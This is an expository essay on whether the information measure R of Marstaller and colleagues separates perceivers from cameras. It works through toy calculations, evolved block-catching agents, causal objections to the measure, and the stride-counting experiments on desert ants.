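$$R = H(E|S) - H(E|S,M) = 0 - 0 = 0$$

whatever $M$ is. This holds for any brain as much as for a recorder. Suppose two people look at a chessboard in good light, and that their eyes take in the whole position at once. If $E$ is the position of the pieces, $R$ is zero for the grandmaster and for the person who has never played. It can be positive only if $E$ includes something the board does not show, such as whose turn it is.

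$R$ cannot exceed $H(E|S)$, the uncertainty that the sensors leave. A low score may therefore come from a simple interior or from a good sensor, so two agents' scores are comparable only if their sensors are about equally informative. Marstaller and colleagues in effect arranged for this by giving all their agents the same sensors, with a blind spot in the middle that makes most sensor patterns ambiguous.

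The last system has no memory of the lamp at all. A camera has a switch that makes the chip put out either a normal image or a negative. Someone sets the switch by tossing a fair coin. Let $E$ be the lamp, $M$ the position of the switch, and $S$ the chip's output, which is the exclusive-or of the two: it is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The switch carries no information about the lamp, since a coin toss set it:

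$$I(E;M) = 0$$

The output alone carries none either, because a bright pixel may mean a lit lamp or a dark lamp in negative. The two together reveal the lamp completely:

$$R = H(E|S) - H(E|S,M) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The switch gets the highest score possible in a world of one lamp. In the subtraction formula, the three-way term must be $0 - 1 = -1$ bit. Schossau and colleagues note that this term can be negative. When it is negative, reading it as an amount of shared information is misleading. Information that two variables provide only in combination is called synergy, and Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) mention the exclusive-or as its standard example in *The Information Theory of Individuality*.

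Synergy can be useful to a perceiver, so it is not merely a defect of the measure. When an image slides across the retina, either the object has moved or the eye has turned. A record of the command sent to the eye muscles may carry no information about the object by itself, but a perceiver that combines it with the image can tell which happened. However, $R$ is the same whether or not anything in the system combines the two sources. In the camera with the switch, only the person doing the calculation combines them. Albantakis points out more generally that $R$ does not show whether the information plays any causal role in what the agent does.

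### The whole history of the input

The recorder's score goes back to zero if the measure conditions on every sensor state so far, not just the current one. Its stored frame also came in through the sensor, one step earlier, so one could say that its inputs fully determine its states, if "inputs" includes earlier ones.

Suppose a device updates its internal state by a fixed rule $g$, so that $M_t = g(M_{t-1}, S_t)$, and that it always starts in the same state $m_0$. Then

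$$M_1 = g(m_0, S_1), \qquad M_2 = g(g(m_0, S_1), S_2)$$

and so on. At every step $M_t$ is some function of $S_1, \dots, S_t$, however complicated. The two-line proof applies again, with the whole history in place of $S$:

$$I(E_t; M_t | S_1, \dots, S_t) = 0$$

The recorder now scores zero, and so does the camera with a full memory card, as long as the card started out blank. Unfortunately, the argument holds for any $g$, so a deterministic system that spends years learning a city's streets also scores zero, since the same starting state and inputs would have produced the same knowledge. The agents that Marstaller and colleagues evolved also score zero if they start each trial in the same state. Some of these agents are controlled by Markov brains, which are networks of logic gates. Markov brains can in principle use random gates, but Marstaller and colleagues allowed only deterministic ones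 for this task.

The phrase "fully determined by its sensor inputs" is ambiguous. If it refers only to current inputs, it is true of a camera without storage but false of a video recorder. If it refers to all the inputs the system has ever had, it is true of the camera, the recorder and any deterministic brain with a fixed starting state. Under either reading, Premise 2 can exclude the simplest camera, but it does not by itself separate cameras from brains.

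Real brains are noisy and do not all start out alike. Random events inside a system carry no information about the outside world unless the system acts on them. For example, a device could toss an internal coin, use the result to switch a lamp behind it on or off, and store that result. It would then have one bit of information about the lamp that no sensor history contains. A varying starting state also carries information if it already correlates with the world, as when a factory presets each camera to the time zone of the country it ships to. These are real exceptions to the proof, but neither is a plausible account of what perceivers have and cameras lack.

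A compromise is to condition on a limited stretch of the past. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, did this with evolved agents that had to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. In the easiest version, the two symbols always had the same meaning. In two harder versions, their meaning changed at random from trial to trial, so an agent did best by working out the code and remembering it. For the 97 agents that completed all the paths, Albantakis calculated how much entropy remained in the hidden and motor units, given the sensor states of the previous four steps.

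In the easy version, almost nothing was left because the last four inputs accounted for the agents' internal states. In the harder versions, about one bit remained. When there were two symbols, Albantakis thinks this bit was probably the agent's memory of which symbol meant which turn in the current trial. The bit must also have come from the senses, but more than four steps earlier, so conditioning on the inputs from the whole trial would remove it.

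This is a sensible way to find memory, and it treats the one-frame recorder correctly, since a window of four steps covers its single stored frame. But a memory card can hold a picture for years, and a camera that has kept a picture from before the window still has entropy left over, however long the window is. The length of the window separates systems by how long they keep information, and a camera can keep it longer than most animals.

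### What the measure holds fixed

To calculate $R$, Marstaller and colleagues put one agent into its simulated world, record the states of both as the agent behaves, and estimate the probabilities from the recording. Any part of the agent that never changes during the recording has zero entropy, so it shares no information with anything else. Fixed wiring can therefore contribute to $R$ only by affecting how the other parts vary.

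For example, the edge that casts the shadow on a horizontal sundial has to slope at an angle equal to the latitude, so a dial made for Edinburgh is steeper than one made for Rome. Someone who finds a well-made sundial in a box can measure the slope and work out roughly how far north it belongs. But for a single sundial in a single garden, neither the slope nor the latitude varies, so the mutual information between them is zero.

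In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much fixed behaviour can reveal when the environment is allowed to vary. Their environment has $n$ states, and the agent can take one of $m$ actions in each. A policy assigns one action to each state, so there are $m^n$ possible policies. At the outset, every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. Somebody then learns which policy is best at collecting a given reward, and the calculation gives how much this reveals about the environment.

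The proof uses a symmetry. Take an environment in which one policy is optimal and pick any other policy. Wherever the two policies prescribe different actions, swap the effects of those actions. The result is an equally likely environment in which the other policy is optimal. Every policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and apart from ties, which have probability zero, only one policy is optimal in each. Learning the best policy narrows the possibilities to a fraction $1/m^n$ of what they were, which amounts to

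$$\log_2 m^n = n\log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

With three states and two actions there are eight policies, and the optimal one provides exactly three bits. This holds for any reward that varies between states.

The same policy contributes nothing to $R$ if the agent always uses it in the same world. The two results do not conflict, because Harwood and colleagues average over worlds, while Marstaller and colleagues average over the moments of one agent's behaviour in one world. But the choice affects what $R$ includes. Human vision relies on an assumption that light usually comes from above, which helps to distinguish bumps from dents. If this assumption is fixed in someone's visual system, $R$ will not include it as information about where light comes from, however well it fits the world. Anyone who thinks evolution can build representations into an animal will regard this as a serious omission.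 Marstaller and colleagues would probably accept it, since they think evolution produces the capacity to represent, and the representations themselves form as the agent deals with its environment.

### Where the sensor ends

The value of $R$ also depends on which parts of a system count as sensors. Point two photosites at the same lamp, and let each give the wrong reading with probability 0.2, independently of the other. If both count as sensors, there is nothing left inside to have a score. Now count one of them as $S$ and the other as $M$. They agree with probability 0.68, and when they do, they are both wrong in $0.04/0.68 \approx 5.9$ per cent of cases, which leaves 0.323 bits of uncertainty. When they disagree, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off and one full bit remains. So

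$$H(E|S,M) \approx 0.68 \times 0.323 + 0.32 \times 1 \approx 0.54$$

$$R \approx 0.722 - 0.54 \approx 0.18 \text{ bits}$$

This score is higher than the recorder's, even though the device has no memory and its only "internal state" is a part of its sensor mislabelled as internal.

In a simulation, the line between sensor and internal state is easy to draw, because the programmer decides which variables the world sets directly. It is harder to draw in real devices. Some image sensors have memory built into the chip. If the whole chip counts as the sensor, a frame stored there adds nothing to $R$, but the same frame on a memory card a centimetre away might. The retina raises a similar problem, because its cells adjust their sensitivity according to the light of the preceding seconds and minutes. If the whole retina is the sensor, this adjustment is part of $S$. If only the light-sensitive pigment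 is, the adjustment is an internal state that carries information about how bright it was a minute ago, and it would count towards $R$.

The choice of boundary can guarantee a score of zero. A Markov blanket is a set of states that, once known, makes the inside of a system independent of the outside. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) divides it into sensory states, through which the world affects the interior, and active states, through which the interior affects the world. If $S$ is a Markov blanket and $M$ is everything inside it, then $I(E;M|S) = 0$ by definition, for a person as much as for a camera. A positive $R$ therefore shows that the chosen sensor states do not form a complete blanket. The interior may have kept something from earlier, which is what the measure is meant to find, or the experimenter may have put part of the sensor on the wrong side of the boundary.

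Related measures have a similar difficulty with the line between system and environment. *Autonomy* (2008), which proposes a measure of how far a system determines its own states, refers to "the seemingly innocent system-environment distinction" that it had taken for granted. Krakauer and colleagues try to calculate where the line falls by adding variables to a system one at a time and checking whether the enlarged system is better at predicting its own future. On their measures of autonomy, a larger system never does worse than a smaller one, so the natural place to stop is where adding variables no longer brings any gain. Adding a second animal's limbs, for instance, would do little to improve predictions of the first animal's behaviour. This method could show where an animal ends, but it was not designed to show where its sensors end, and $R$ requires both boundaries.

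$R$ also depends on the choice of $E$. Albantakis points out that an outside observer has to select and categorise the features of the environment before anyone can calculate $R$, so the information is meaningful to the investigator, whether or not it matters to the agent.

### A measure that gives the camera credit

In 2006, Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a different measure, non-trivial informational closure, which doesn't require dividing a system into sensors and interior. Biehl and Kanai explain in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (2020) that it was meant to capture modelling in the abstract, without having to identify particular structures in the system as models or representations.

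Let $Y_t$ be the state of the whole system at time $t$ and $E_t$ the state of its environment. In the notation of Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, who base a theory of consciousness on the measure,

$$\mathrm{NTIC} = I(Y_{t+1};E_t) - I(Y_{t+1};E_t|Y_t)$$

The first term is the information that the environment provides about the system's next state. The second is the information flow from the environment into the system, which is what the environment adds about that next state for someone who already knows the system's present state. A system is informationally closed if this flow is zero. A stone in a sealed box is trivially closed, because the environment provides no information about it. A tide clock is closed in a more interesting way. Its hand tracks the tide, but anyone who knows the hand's present position can work out the next one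 without looking at the water.

A camera does well on this measure. Let it film the lamp that keeps its state with probability 0.9, with a perfect sensor and a delay of one step, so that $Y_{t+1} = E_t$. The environment then fixes the camera's next state completely, and the first term is 1 bit. The camera's present state is the previous state of the lamp, so the second term is the uncertainty about the lamp given its previous state:

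$$H(E_t|E_{t-1}) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

$$\mathrm{NTIC} \approx 1 - 0.47 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

If the lamp strictly alternates between on and off, the second term is zero and the camera scores a full bit. The camera is then perfectly closed, although it has only copied a predictable lamp.

Bertschinger and colleagues had already described this case, which Chang and colleagues call "passive adaptation", as opposed to modelling. Chang and colleagues reply that in realistic conditions a system observes only part of its environment, and does so unreliably. If the environment is more predictable than the observations of it, a system that models the environment can score higher than one that copies its observations. That may be enough for ranking systems, but a camera filming something predictable still gets a positive score, and Marstaller and colleagues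 wanted it to get zero.

The figure of 0.53 bits is also the information that the recorder with the perfect sensor shared with the lamp, all of which $R$ subtracted. The two match because NTIC is, by its formula, the three-way term for $E_t$, $Y_{t+1}$ and $Y_t$. In the recorder, the next state, $Y_{t+1}$, is the current reading, $S$, and the present state, $Y_t$, is the previous reading, $M$. NTIC therefore equals $I(E;M;S)$, the information about the lamp that the interior shares with the senses, which $R$ subtracts. With the noisy sensor, the stored reading shares 0.17 bits with the lamp, of which 0.11 count towards $R$ and 0.06 towards NTIC. *Community First Theory*, which applies NTIC to a cell and its siblings, interprets it as the redundancy between predicting the cell's next state from the cell itself and predicting it from the siblings.

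NTIC also has trouble with synergy. Suppose a lamp is randomly on or off at each step, and a device changes its state whenever the lamp is on. The lamp alone provides no information about the device's next state, but the lamp and the device's present state together determine it, so the score is $0 - 1 = -1$ bit. A high score doesn't guarantee closure either, as Albantakis noted in 2021. The camera filming the lamp still takes in 0.47 bits at every step.

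Biehl and Kanai worked out the score for a device that keeps a tally of heads and tails over a series of independent tosses of the same coin. They use a version of the measure in which the first term covers all past observations, so the score is the entropy of the tally minus the entropy of a single toss. For a fair coin, the score is about 3.4 bits after 100 tosses, and it grows without limit. Although the device only counts, it is natural to describe it as modelling the coin, because a statistician would need exactly this tally to estimate the coin's bias by Bayesian methods. Biehl and Kanai concede that the modelling "really is just an interpretation". On $R$, with the current toss as $E$, the tally of earlier tosses scores zero, because past tosses of a fair coin carry no information about the present one.

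## Simulated agents that evolved internal states about their world

Marstaller and colleagues tested whether simulated evolution would produce representations by giving the agents poor sensors and a task that can't be solved from current sensor readings alone.

### The block-catching task

The agent sits on the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid. The left and right edges join, so whatever leaves on one side comes back on the other. One block at a time falls from the top, moving one square down and one square sideways at each step, always in the same direction. The agent should catch small blocks, which are two squares wide, and avoid large ones, which are four squares wide. At each step it can move one square left or right or stay where it is. It catches the block if the two overlap at all at the twentieth step.

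The agent is six squares wide, with two sensors at each end and a blind spot of two squares between the pairs. A sensor is on whenever part of a block is above it. The four sensors can produce eight patterns, and only three of them identify the block's size. If both inner sensors are on and the outer ones are off, a large block is straddling the gap, and if a single inner sensor is on, the block is small. The other five patterns fit either size. When only the left pair is on, for example, a small block could be in one position or a large block in any of three. A small block directly above the blind spot turns no sensors on.

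An agent that keeps some trace of earlier readings can do better. Suppose it stands still while a block drifts to the right above it. A small block turns on the left pair of sensors for one step and a large block for three steps in a row, so the agent can tell them apart by the next reading. It also needs at least two readings to detect which way the block is moving, because no single pattern reveals direction. According to Marstaller and colleagues, agents can solve this version of the task only by using memory, though they do not show the data. In Randall Beer's earlier version, in which circles and diamonds fell straight down, an agent could succeed without memory.

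Two sizes, two directions and 20 starting positions give 80 starting conditions, and an agent's fitness is the share of these it gets right. An agent that never moves gets 36 right, because 14 of the 40 small blocks land on it and 22 of the 40 large ones miss it.

### The two kinds of controller

Marstaller and colleagues evolved agents with two kinds of network, each with 16 nodes: four sensors, two motors and ten internal nodes. In one kind, the Markov brain, every node is either on or off. Each logic gate reads the states of up to four nodes and uses a lookup table to set the states of up to four nodes. A node turns off at every step unless a gate turns it on, so the network can keep information only by rewriting it at each step.

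One network with a perfect score shows how this works. The rule for its node 6 is

$$m_6(t+1) = \text{not } m_4(t) \ \text{ and } \ \big(s_0(t) \text{ or } m_6(t)\big)$$

where $s_0$ is one of the sensors. When that sensor comes on, node 6 comes on one step later (provided that node 4 is off), and it then keeps itself on after the block has moved away, until node 4 resets it. Other nodes in the network read the motors, which gives the network a record of how the agent has just moved. As a whole the network is much harder to follow. Marstaller and colleagues wrote out the rules for all its working nodes and still called the design "epistemically opaque".

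The other kind of controller is an artificial neural network. Its internal nodes take any value between −1 and 1, and each gate adds up its weighted inputs and maps the sum into that range. To calculate $R$, Marstaller and colleagues rounded these values to on or off. Evolution could change the wiring of both kinds of controller, the neural network's weights, and the other controller's tables.

A string of numbers, the genome, describes each network. Every generation had 100 agents, and each faced all 80 conditions. The score used for selection was multiplied by 1.1 for each success and divided by 1.1 for each failure, so turning one failure into a success raised it by 21 per cent. Agents with higher scores left more copies on average, and the copies contained random changes. Marstaller and colleagues ran this for 10,000 generations, 200 times for each kind of network, then traced the most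 successful agent of each run back to its random ancestor, calculating $R$ along the way.

Marstaller and colleagues did not expect any agent to distinguish all 1,600 possible states of the simulated world, so they reduced $E$ to four binary features: whether any sensor is on, whether the block is to the left or right of the agent, whether it is large or small, and whether it is moving left or right. They calculated $R$ for the four features together and for each one separately.

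The first of these is an odd choice because the sensor states already determine whether any sensor is on. If the world and the sensors are recorded at the same moment, this feature cannot add anything to $R$.

### What the networks achieved

Markov brains reached a perfect score in 18 of the 200 runs. No neural network did. The best network got 77 of the 80 decisions right, although the networks' fitness was still rising when the runs ended. Average $R$ rose over the generations in both kinds, but rose further in the Markov brains.

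At the end of the runs, Marstaller and colleagues checked whether the fitter networks also had higher $R$, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For the 200 Markov brains it was 0.55, far too strong to be chance. For the 200 neural networks it was −0.10, with $P = 0.15$, so unrelated quantities would give a correlation at least this strong about 15 per cent of the time.

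In the published paper, Marstaller and colleagues conclude more broadly that $R$ increases with fitness "independent of the system used", and suggest that the measure could be applied to more complex and more natural systems. Average fitness and average $R$ both rose over 10,000 generations in the neural networks, but they could have risen for separate reasons, and the networks that played better did not have more $R$. The paper also mentions an earlier experiment with neural networks whose wiring could not change, in which fitness rose while $R$ stayed roughly constant. The results support a link between $R$ and success for Markov brains in this task, but not for cognitive systems in general.

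Marstaller and colleagues tentatively suggest that the difference arises because a gate that can only add up and squeeze its inputs may have trouble forming memories, whereas a logic gate can implement any rule. This is plausible, but it means the neural networks got up to 77 decisions right in some way that $R$ did not track.

Even the correlation for Markov brains has a possible weakness, because some of the increase in $R$ could come from where the agents stood. All the agents have the same sensors, but a skilled agent moves differently from a clumsy one and so sees different things. An agent that avoids large blocks early will spend more time with all its sensors off, which leaves more uncertainty about the world and raises the maximum that $R$ can reach. The paper does not separate this effect from changes in the agents' internal states.

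$R$ was higher for the world's state one step earlier than for its present state, peaked at two steps earlier, and was lower at three. Marstaller and colleagues attribute the peak to the networks' processing time, since signals take at least two steps to lead to a decision and the agent must decide soon afterwards to arrive in time. That may be right, but a video recorder with a one-frame delay also scores higher for the past than for the present. The feature "any sensor on" probably contributes as well, because present sensor readings determine its present value but not its earlier ones.

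### Later experiments with the measure

In work that first appeared in 2015, Schossau and colleagues made $R$ part of what evolution selected for. They multiplied an agent's ordinary score by

$$1 + \frac{R}{R_{\max}}$$

so that an agent with the highest possible $R$ would double its score, which is worth about seven extra correct decisions. Their reasoning was that a mutation may improve a network's grasp of the world before the agent can make use of it, and such a mutation would normally be lost. They tried eight different measures in this way, with 128 runs for each.

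Agents selected partly for $R$ learned the task in fewer generations and performed it better on average. So did agents selected for any of four other measures. The two most effective were genome length and the sparseness of the connections, neither of which has anything to do with the world outside the agent. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding $R$ helps the search for good networks, which is useful to engineers, but it does not show that the agents succeed by using the information that $R$ measures. Schossau and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might represent an approaching threat and fail to respond, or do well using only its sensors.

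The neural networks did much better in a later comparison. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, used a world 16 squares wide and 32 high and dropped the odd feature, keeping position, size and direction. They evolved 400 populations each of Markov brains, recurrent neural networks (which feed some of their outputs back in as inputs) and LSTM networks (a recurrent design with an additional channel for holding information over time). Perfect scores were reached in 154 populations of Markov brains, 130 of recurrent networks and 64 of LSTM networks. Neural networks can therefore evolve to do this kind of task, although every one in the 2013 study failed.

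Hintze and colleagues also examined where in a network the information is. They calculated $R$ for each node and each of the three features, and called a node "smeared" to the extent that it carried information about several features at once. If a node has 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about position and 0.3 about size, the overlap for each pair is the smaller of its two values, and the node's total is $0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7$ bits. They applied the same method to features spread over several nodes. By both measures, Markov brains were the least smeared and recurrent networks the most. When they replaced some sensor readings with random ones, the performance of Markov brains also fell the least and that of recurrent networks the most.

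They take this as evidence that smeared representations make a network fragile. But their regression line for smearing and robustness is based on only three averages, one for each kind of network, and the three kinds differ in many other ways. For instance, a node in a Markov brain is on or off, while nodes in the other two take continuous values. They also remark that a recurrent network is built to hold information, so it probably has some $R$ from the start but still has to evolve a way of using it. This remark is more relevant to the camera argument because it implies that $R$ can be positive before the information is of any use to the agent.

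But agents can also succeed with surprisingly little internal information. In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021) studied agents with eight memory nodes in a harder version of the task. The agents had to catch blocks two squares wide, and blocks three squares wide only if those blocks were moving right. Bohm and colleagues searched every combination of memory nodes in three Markov brains that never made a mistake, looking for information about the block. Even in the last quarter of the block's fall, the nodes lacked full information about many of the features that an observer would expect the agent to need.

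In the simplest of the three brains, the memory nodes by then determined only which way the agent moved. The agent had already positioned itself so that a block two squares wide was over its blind spot, or so that it was out from under a block it had to avoid. Bohm and colleagues suggest that a brain may forget the block's size once it has committed to a course, or that agents store information in their position relative to the block and retrieve it through their sensors. The second possibility resembles Brooks's approach of letting his robots keep looking at the world. $R$ does not count information stored this way.

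Bohm and colleagues also studied an evolved brain that had to repeat inputs after a delay in a separate memory test. They found that two of its nodes together completely determined one of the outputs, although neither node alone carried any information about it. The output was the exclusive-or of the two nodes, as in the camera with the negative switch, but here a gate actually combined them.

### Albantakis's objection

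Albantakis accepts that $R$ tends to increase as agents adapt, but objects that a correlation between internal states and features chosen by an observer does not show that those states cause anything the agent does. She also thinks the values of $R$ are small. The 2013 agents reached only about 0.6 bits, and in a simpler task of catching blocks one square wide and avoiding blocks three wide, agents with two internal nodes achieved perfect scores.

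A simple case shows that the objection can be right. Suppose node A comes on when the block is large and the motors respond to it, while node B always has the same state as A but no gate reads it. A and B carry the same information about the block, so they have the same $R$, but removing A ruins the agent's performance while removing B changes nothing. On the question of use, $R$ is as permissive as the loosest notion of representation that Baker and colleagues describe, which counts information whether or not it influences behaviour.

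A similar ambiguity appeared in the most complex of the three evolved brains that Bohm and colleagues analysed. The next state of one motor could be worked out equally well from a set of nodes containing a sensor or from a set containing a memory node instead. The wiring permitted both, so the wiring diagram did not show whether the action depended on what the agent was sensing or on what it had stored.

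Marstaller and colleagues had some evidence of causal influence. In their deterministic networks, the present states of the nodes fix the next states of the motors, so the other nodes must determine whatever the sensors do not determine about the next action. They measured this as $H(A_{t+1}|S_t)$, where $A$ stands for the motor states, and it increased over the course of evolution, especially in the Markov brains. So internal states increasingly drove the agents' actions. But the sensors would also fail to predict the actions of a network that turned left at every fifth step by counting, and its counter need not be about blocks. The paper also describes a knockout test, which forces a node to stay on or off and checks whether fitness changes. This test identifies nodes that do nothing, such as B, but it does not show that a working node matters because of its information about size.

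Researchers have since developed better causal tools for such agents. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, work backwards from an action to the earlier node states that brought it about. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) has a simple example of the calculation, with a motor that comes on only if both of its inputs are on. Before anyone looks at the motor, the four combinations of inputs count as equally likely. If the motor is on, the probability that both inputs were on rises from one quarter to 1, and the causal strength is

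$$\log_2\frac{1}{1/4} = 2 \text{ bits}$$

One off input is enough to keep the motor off. So if the motor is off, the probability that a given input was off rises only from one half to two thirds, which gives $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.415$ bits.

Juel and colleagues applied the method to block-catching agents with four internal nodes. The internal nodes accounted for a larger share of the causes of movement in agents that had evolved with one sensor instead of two. In one example, a sensor connected directly to both motors did not help cause a particular movement, which a wiring diagram could not have revealed. The analysis provides the causal half of what Albantakis asks for by identifying which nodes produced a movement, but it does not determine what their states were about.

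In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Hintze and Adami, two of the original authors, calculated how much information about handwritten digits passes through each group of hidden nodes on the way to a network's answer, and then disabled the groups. The amount of information explained at least 75 per cent of the variation in the resulting damage to performance in a network assembled from ten separate digit detectors, and at least 45 per cent in an ordinary network trained on all ten digits. They warn that the two methods can give different results, because disabling a node has no effect if another node carries the same information, and disturbing a useless node can upset the output by accident.

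To answer the objection for the block-catchers, a test would have to change only what a state indicates. A researcher could run the same agent twice, once with a small block and once with a large one, and pause both runs at a moment when the sensors show the same pattern. The researcher would then copy the values of the nodes that carry information about size from the large-block run into the other, and let the small-block run continue. If the agent now moves away from a block it would otherwise have caught, those nodes affect its behaviour in the way that information about size should. Copying values from another small-block run should not have this effect. Nodes that are informative only in combination, or that duplicate each other, have to be copied together. With deterministic gates and 80 starting conditions, a researcher could try every suitable pair of runs.

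A camera's memory card has a positive $R$ when the lens cap is on, but it would fail this test, because swapping the stored picture of one street for a picture of another doesn't change how an ordinary camera takes its next photograph.

The test would still depend partly on an observer, since someone has to propose "size" as the feature to swap. In the 2013 task, every large block is also a block to avoid, so no swap could show whether a node indicates the block's size or what to do about it. In the version that Bohm and colleagues used, size alone does not determine what to do, because the agent has to catch a three-square-wide block that moves right and avoid one that moves left. A researcher could swap a node's value between two runs with blocks of the same width moving in opposite directions, and the agent's behaviour would help to show whether the node indicates size or what to do.

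## Memory and perception: does representation begin where sensing ends?

The measure $R$ counts only information about the world that a system's present sensor readings do not already supply. This reflects the view that a system needs representations only for what it cannot currently sense. An animal that can see its food can steer by sight, and it needs something more only when the food is out of sight. On this view, a camera has no representations because it responds only to the light now falling on it.

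If $R$ measures all representation, then nobody represents what is plainly in view. A pedestrian who sees a cab coming is a standard example of mental representation, but seeing the cab adds nothing to $R$ if it is in full view and the light is good. So either the example is bad or $R$ measures only one kind of representation. Philosophers who start from memory and planning tend to favour the first answer, and those who start from perception tend to favour the second.

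### Standing in for something absent

Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, adopted a definition from Haugeland, the philosopher for whom a camera only records. A system represents if it meets three conditions:

1. It coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present to it.
2. It does this by having something else "stand in" for the absent thing.
3. The stand-in belongs to a general representational scheme.

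The third condition excludes one-off arrangements, such as a knot in a handkerchief that reminds someone of an appointment. A diary meets the condition because it can hold any appointment, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* (2026), objects that the condition is circular because it explains a representational system in terms of a representational scheme. The circularity seems avoidable if "scheme" just means a range of possible states that correspond in some regular way to a range of possible situations.

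Clark and Toribio were replying to the enthusiasm for robots like Brooks's. They granted that these robots manage without representations, but argued that this is only because some signal in the surroundings can steer the robot at every moment. "Representation-hungry" problems lack such a signal, either because the thing that matters is absent, as when a shopper buys beans for tomorrow's coffee, or because it is present but has no physical mark of its own. Facchin's example of the second kind is the pope's belongings. A ring, a robe and a staff reflect light differently, and nothing in the light shows that they belong to the pope.

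Clark and Toribio's macaques face both difficulties. A macaque that grooms a high-ranking female tends to get her support in fights, and others that saw the grooming avoid contests with the groomer long afterward. By then the grooming is in the past, and social rank presumably has no single look. Clark and Toribio concluded that some internal representation of the hierarchy is the natural explanation, though they allowed that someone might find another.

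This argument supports $R$ less than it may seem to. It identifies the cases where representation is hardest to do without, but doesn't show that representation is absent from all others. $R$ also covers only the first of the two kinds of representation-hungry problem. Suppose a Vatican guide has for years been able to recognise the pope's belongings at a glance. The look of each object determines the guide's response, so the recognition adds nothing to $R$, even though the guide has solved a problem of the second kind.

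Facchin objects that the argument assumes that when a thing is absent or has no mark of its own, the surroundings don't supply the information needed to deal with it. He imagines Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport, about 60 kilometres from Milan's cathedral, on her first visit to the city. She can't see the cathedral and has no mental map of the route, but she can use signs, a metro map, a phone and help from passers-by. Facchin thinks this situation is normal. He concludes that the cathedral's absence is no reason to assume Benedetta has internal representations, though he doesn't rule them out.

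That is fair about the route, but Benedetta follows the signs for the trains rather than the toilets because she wants to see the cathedral, and she can't get that goal from any sign at Malpensa. Facchin considers a similar objection and replies that answering it would require an account of her mental mechanisms, which his argument does not need. An animal whose surroundings give it very little help would be a more useful example.

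### Ants on stilts and stumps

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* is such an animal. It wanders for a hundred metres or more over flat Saharan ground, often without landmarks, and when it has found food it runs straight back to a nest whose entrance is a tiny hole. Biologists call the method path integration. If the ant has walked stretches of length $d_i$ in directions $\theta_i$, the way home is

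$$\mathbf{h} = -\sum_i d_i\,(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i)$$

An ant that has gone six metres east and then eight metres north is ten metres from its nest, and $\mathbf{h}$ points along a line it has never walked. The ant gets the directions from the sky. How it measures distance was unclear until 2006, when Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested a 1904 idea that the ant keeps a tally of its steps.

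Wittlinger and his colleagues trained ants to walk ten metres along a featureless channel from the nest to a feeder. Then they caught ants at the feeder and changed the length of their legs. They glued stilts made of pig bristles to the legs of some ants, and cut the legs of others halfway down the lower segment. They gave each ant a piece of food, which makes it head for home, and it started back in a second channel parallel to the first. When an ant has gone as far as it "expects" to, it makes a U-turn and paces back and forth around where the nest should be. They took the middle of this search as the ant's estimate of the distance home.

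In high-speed films, other ants on normal legs averaged 13.0 millimetres per stride, so the 10-metre outward journey takes about $10{,}000/13.0 \approx 769$ strides. An ant that takes the same number of strides home on legs of a different length will cover a different distance and miss its starting point.

| Legs on the way home | Stride | Length of 769 strides | Distance walked when the legs had changed at the feeder | Distance walked when the legs were the same both ways |
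|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 13.0 mm | 10.0 m | – | 10.20 m |
| stilts | 14.8 mm | 11.4 m | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| stumps | 8.6 mm | 6.6 m | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The distances walked are medians for groups of 25 ants. The last column shows a second test, for which Wittlinger and his colleagues put the altered ants back in the nest and waited until they next turned up at the feeder. This time the ants had made the outward trip on stilts or stumps too, and they searched in almost exactly the right place. So neither the injury nor the weight of the bristles had caused the first errors.

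The experiment is also evidence that ants don't measure distance by timing their walk. At the normal speed of 0.31 metres per second, the outward trip takes about 32 seconds. Ants on stilts walked slightly slower, at 0.29 metres per second, so in 32 seconds they would have covered only about 9.4 metres, but they walked more than 15. Earlier work had already made the other explanations unlikely. Ants judge distance well whatever load they carry, so they probably don't measure effort. They can also judge distance in complete darkness. In one earlier experiment, ants that relied entirely on the visual motion of the ground would have walked 26 metres instead of 10, but they walked 11.24, so vision contributed less than 8 per cent of the possible effect.

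The prediction fits the ants on stilts less closely than the ants on stumps. Wittlinger and his colleagues could raise the prediction for stilts to 14.25 metres only by assuming that the ants ran at 0.48 metres per second, and few of them came near that speed. A more detailed analysis in 2007 compared the groups at the same number of strides per second and gave better agreement. The experiment therefore establishes the role of strides and the direction of the error more firmly than the size of the overshoot.

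An ant in the channel meets Haugeland's conditions rather well. It coordinates its run with a nest it can't see, hear or smell. Something in the ant persists from the outward trip and determines where it will turn. The same system works for any direction and distance within the ant's range, which seems to be enough of a scheme to meet the third condition. Facchin's point about helpful surroundings is also weak here, because the strip of sky above the channel indicates which way the ant should go but not how far.

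It is harder to say whether the ant's internal state is wrong. After ten metres of the return trip on stilts, the ant runs on as if the nest were still ahead. If its state is about distance, the state misrepresents where the nest is. But if the state is only about strides, it is accurate, because the ant took about 769 strides on the way out and has not yet taken that many on the way back. The ants that made both trips on stilts got home without any information about metres. But an ant needs to get home, and when its leg length changes between the two trips, an accurate stride count does not get it there. To call that failure an error in the state, one has to say what the state is for.

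The failure does not lower $R$, because a consistent error does not reduce mutual information. With the feeder always at ten metres, each value of the ant's tally corresponds to one position in the channel, whether or not the ant is on stilts, so an ant that overshoots would score as high as one that stops in the right place.

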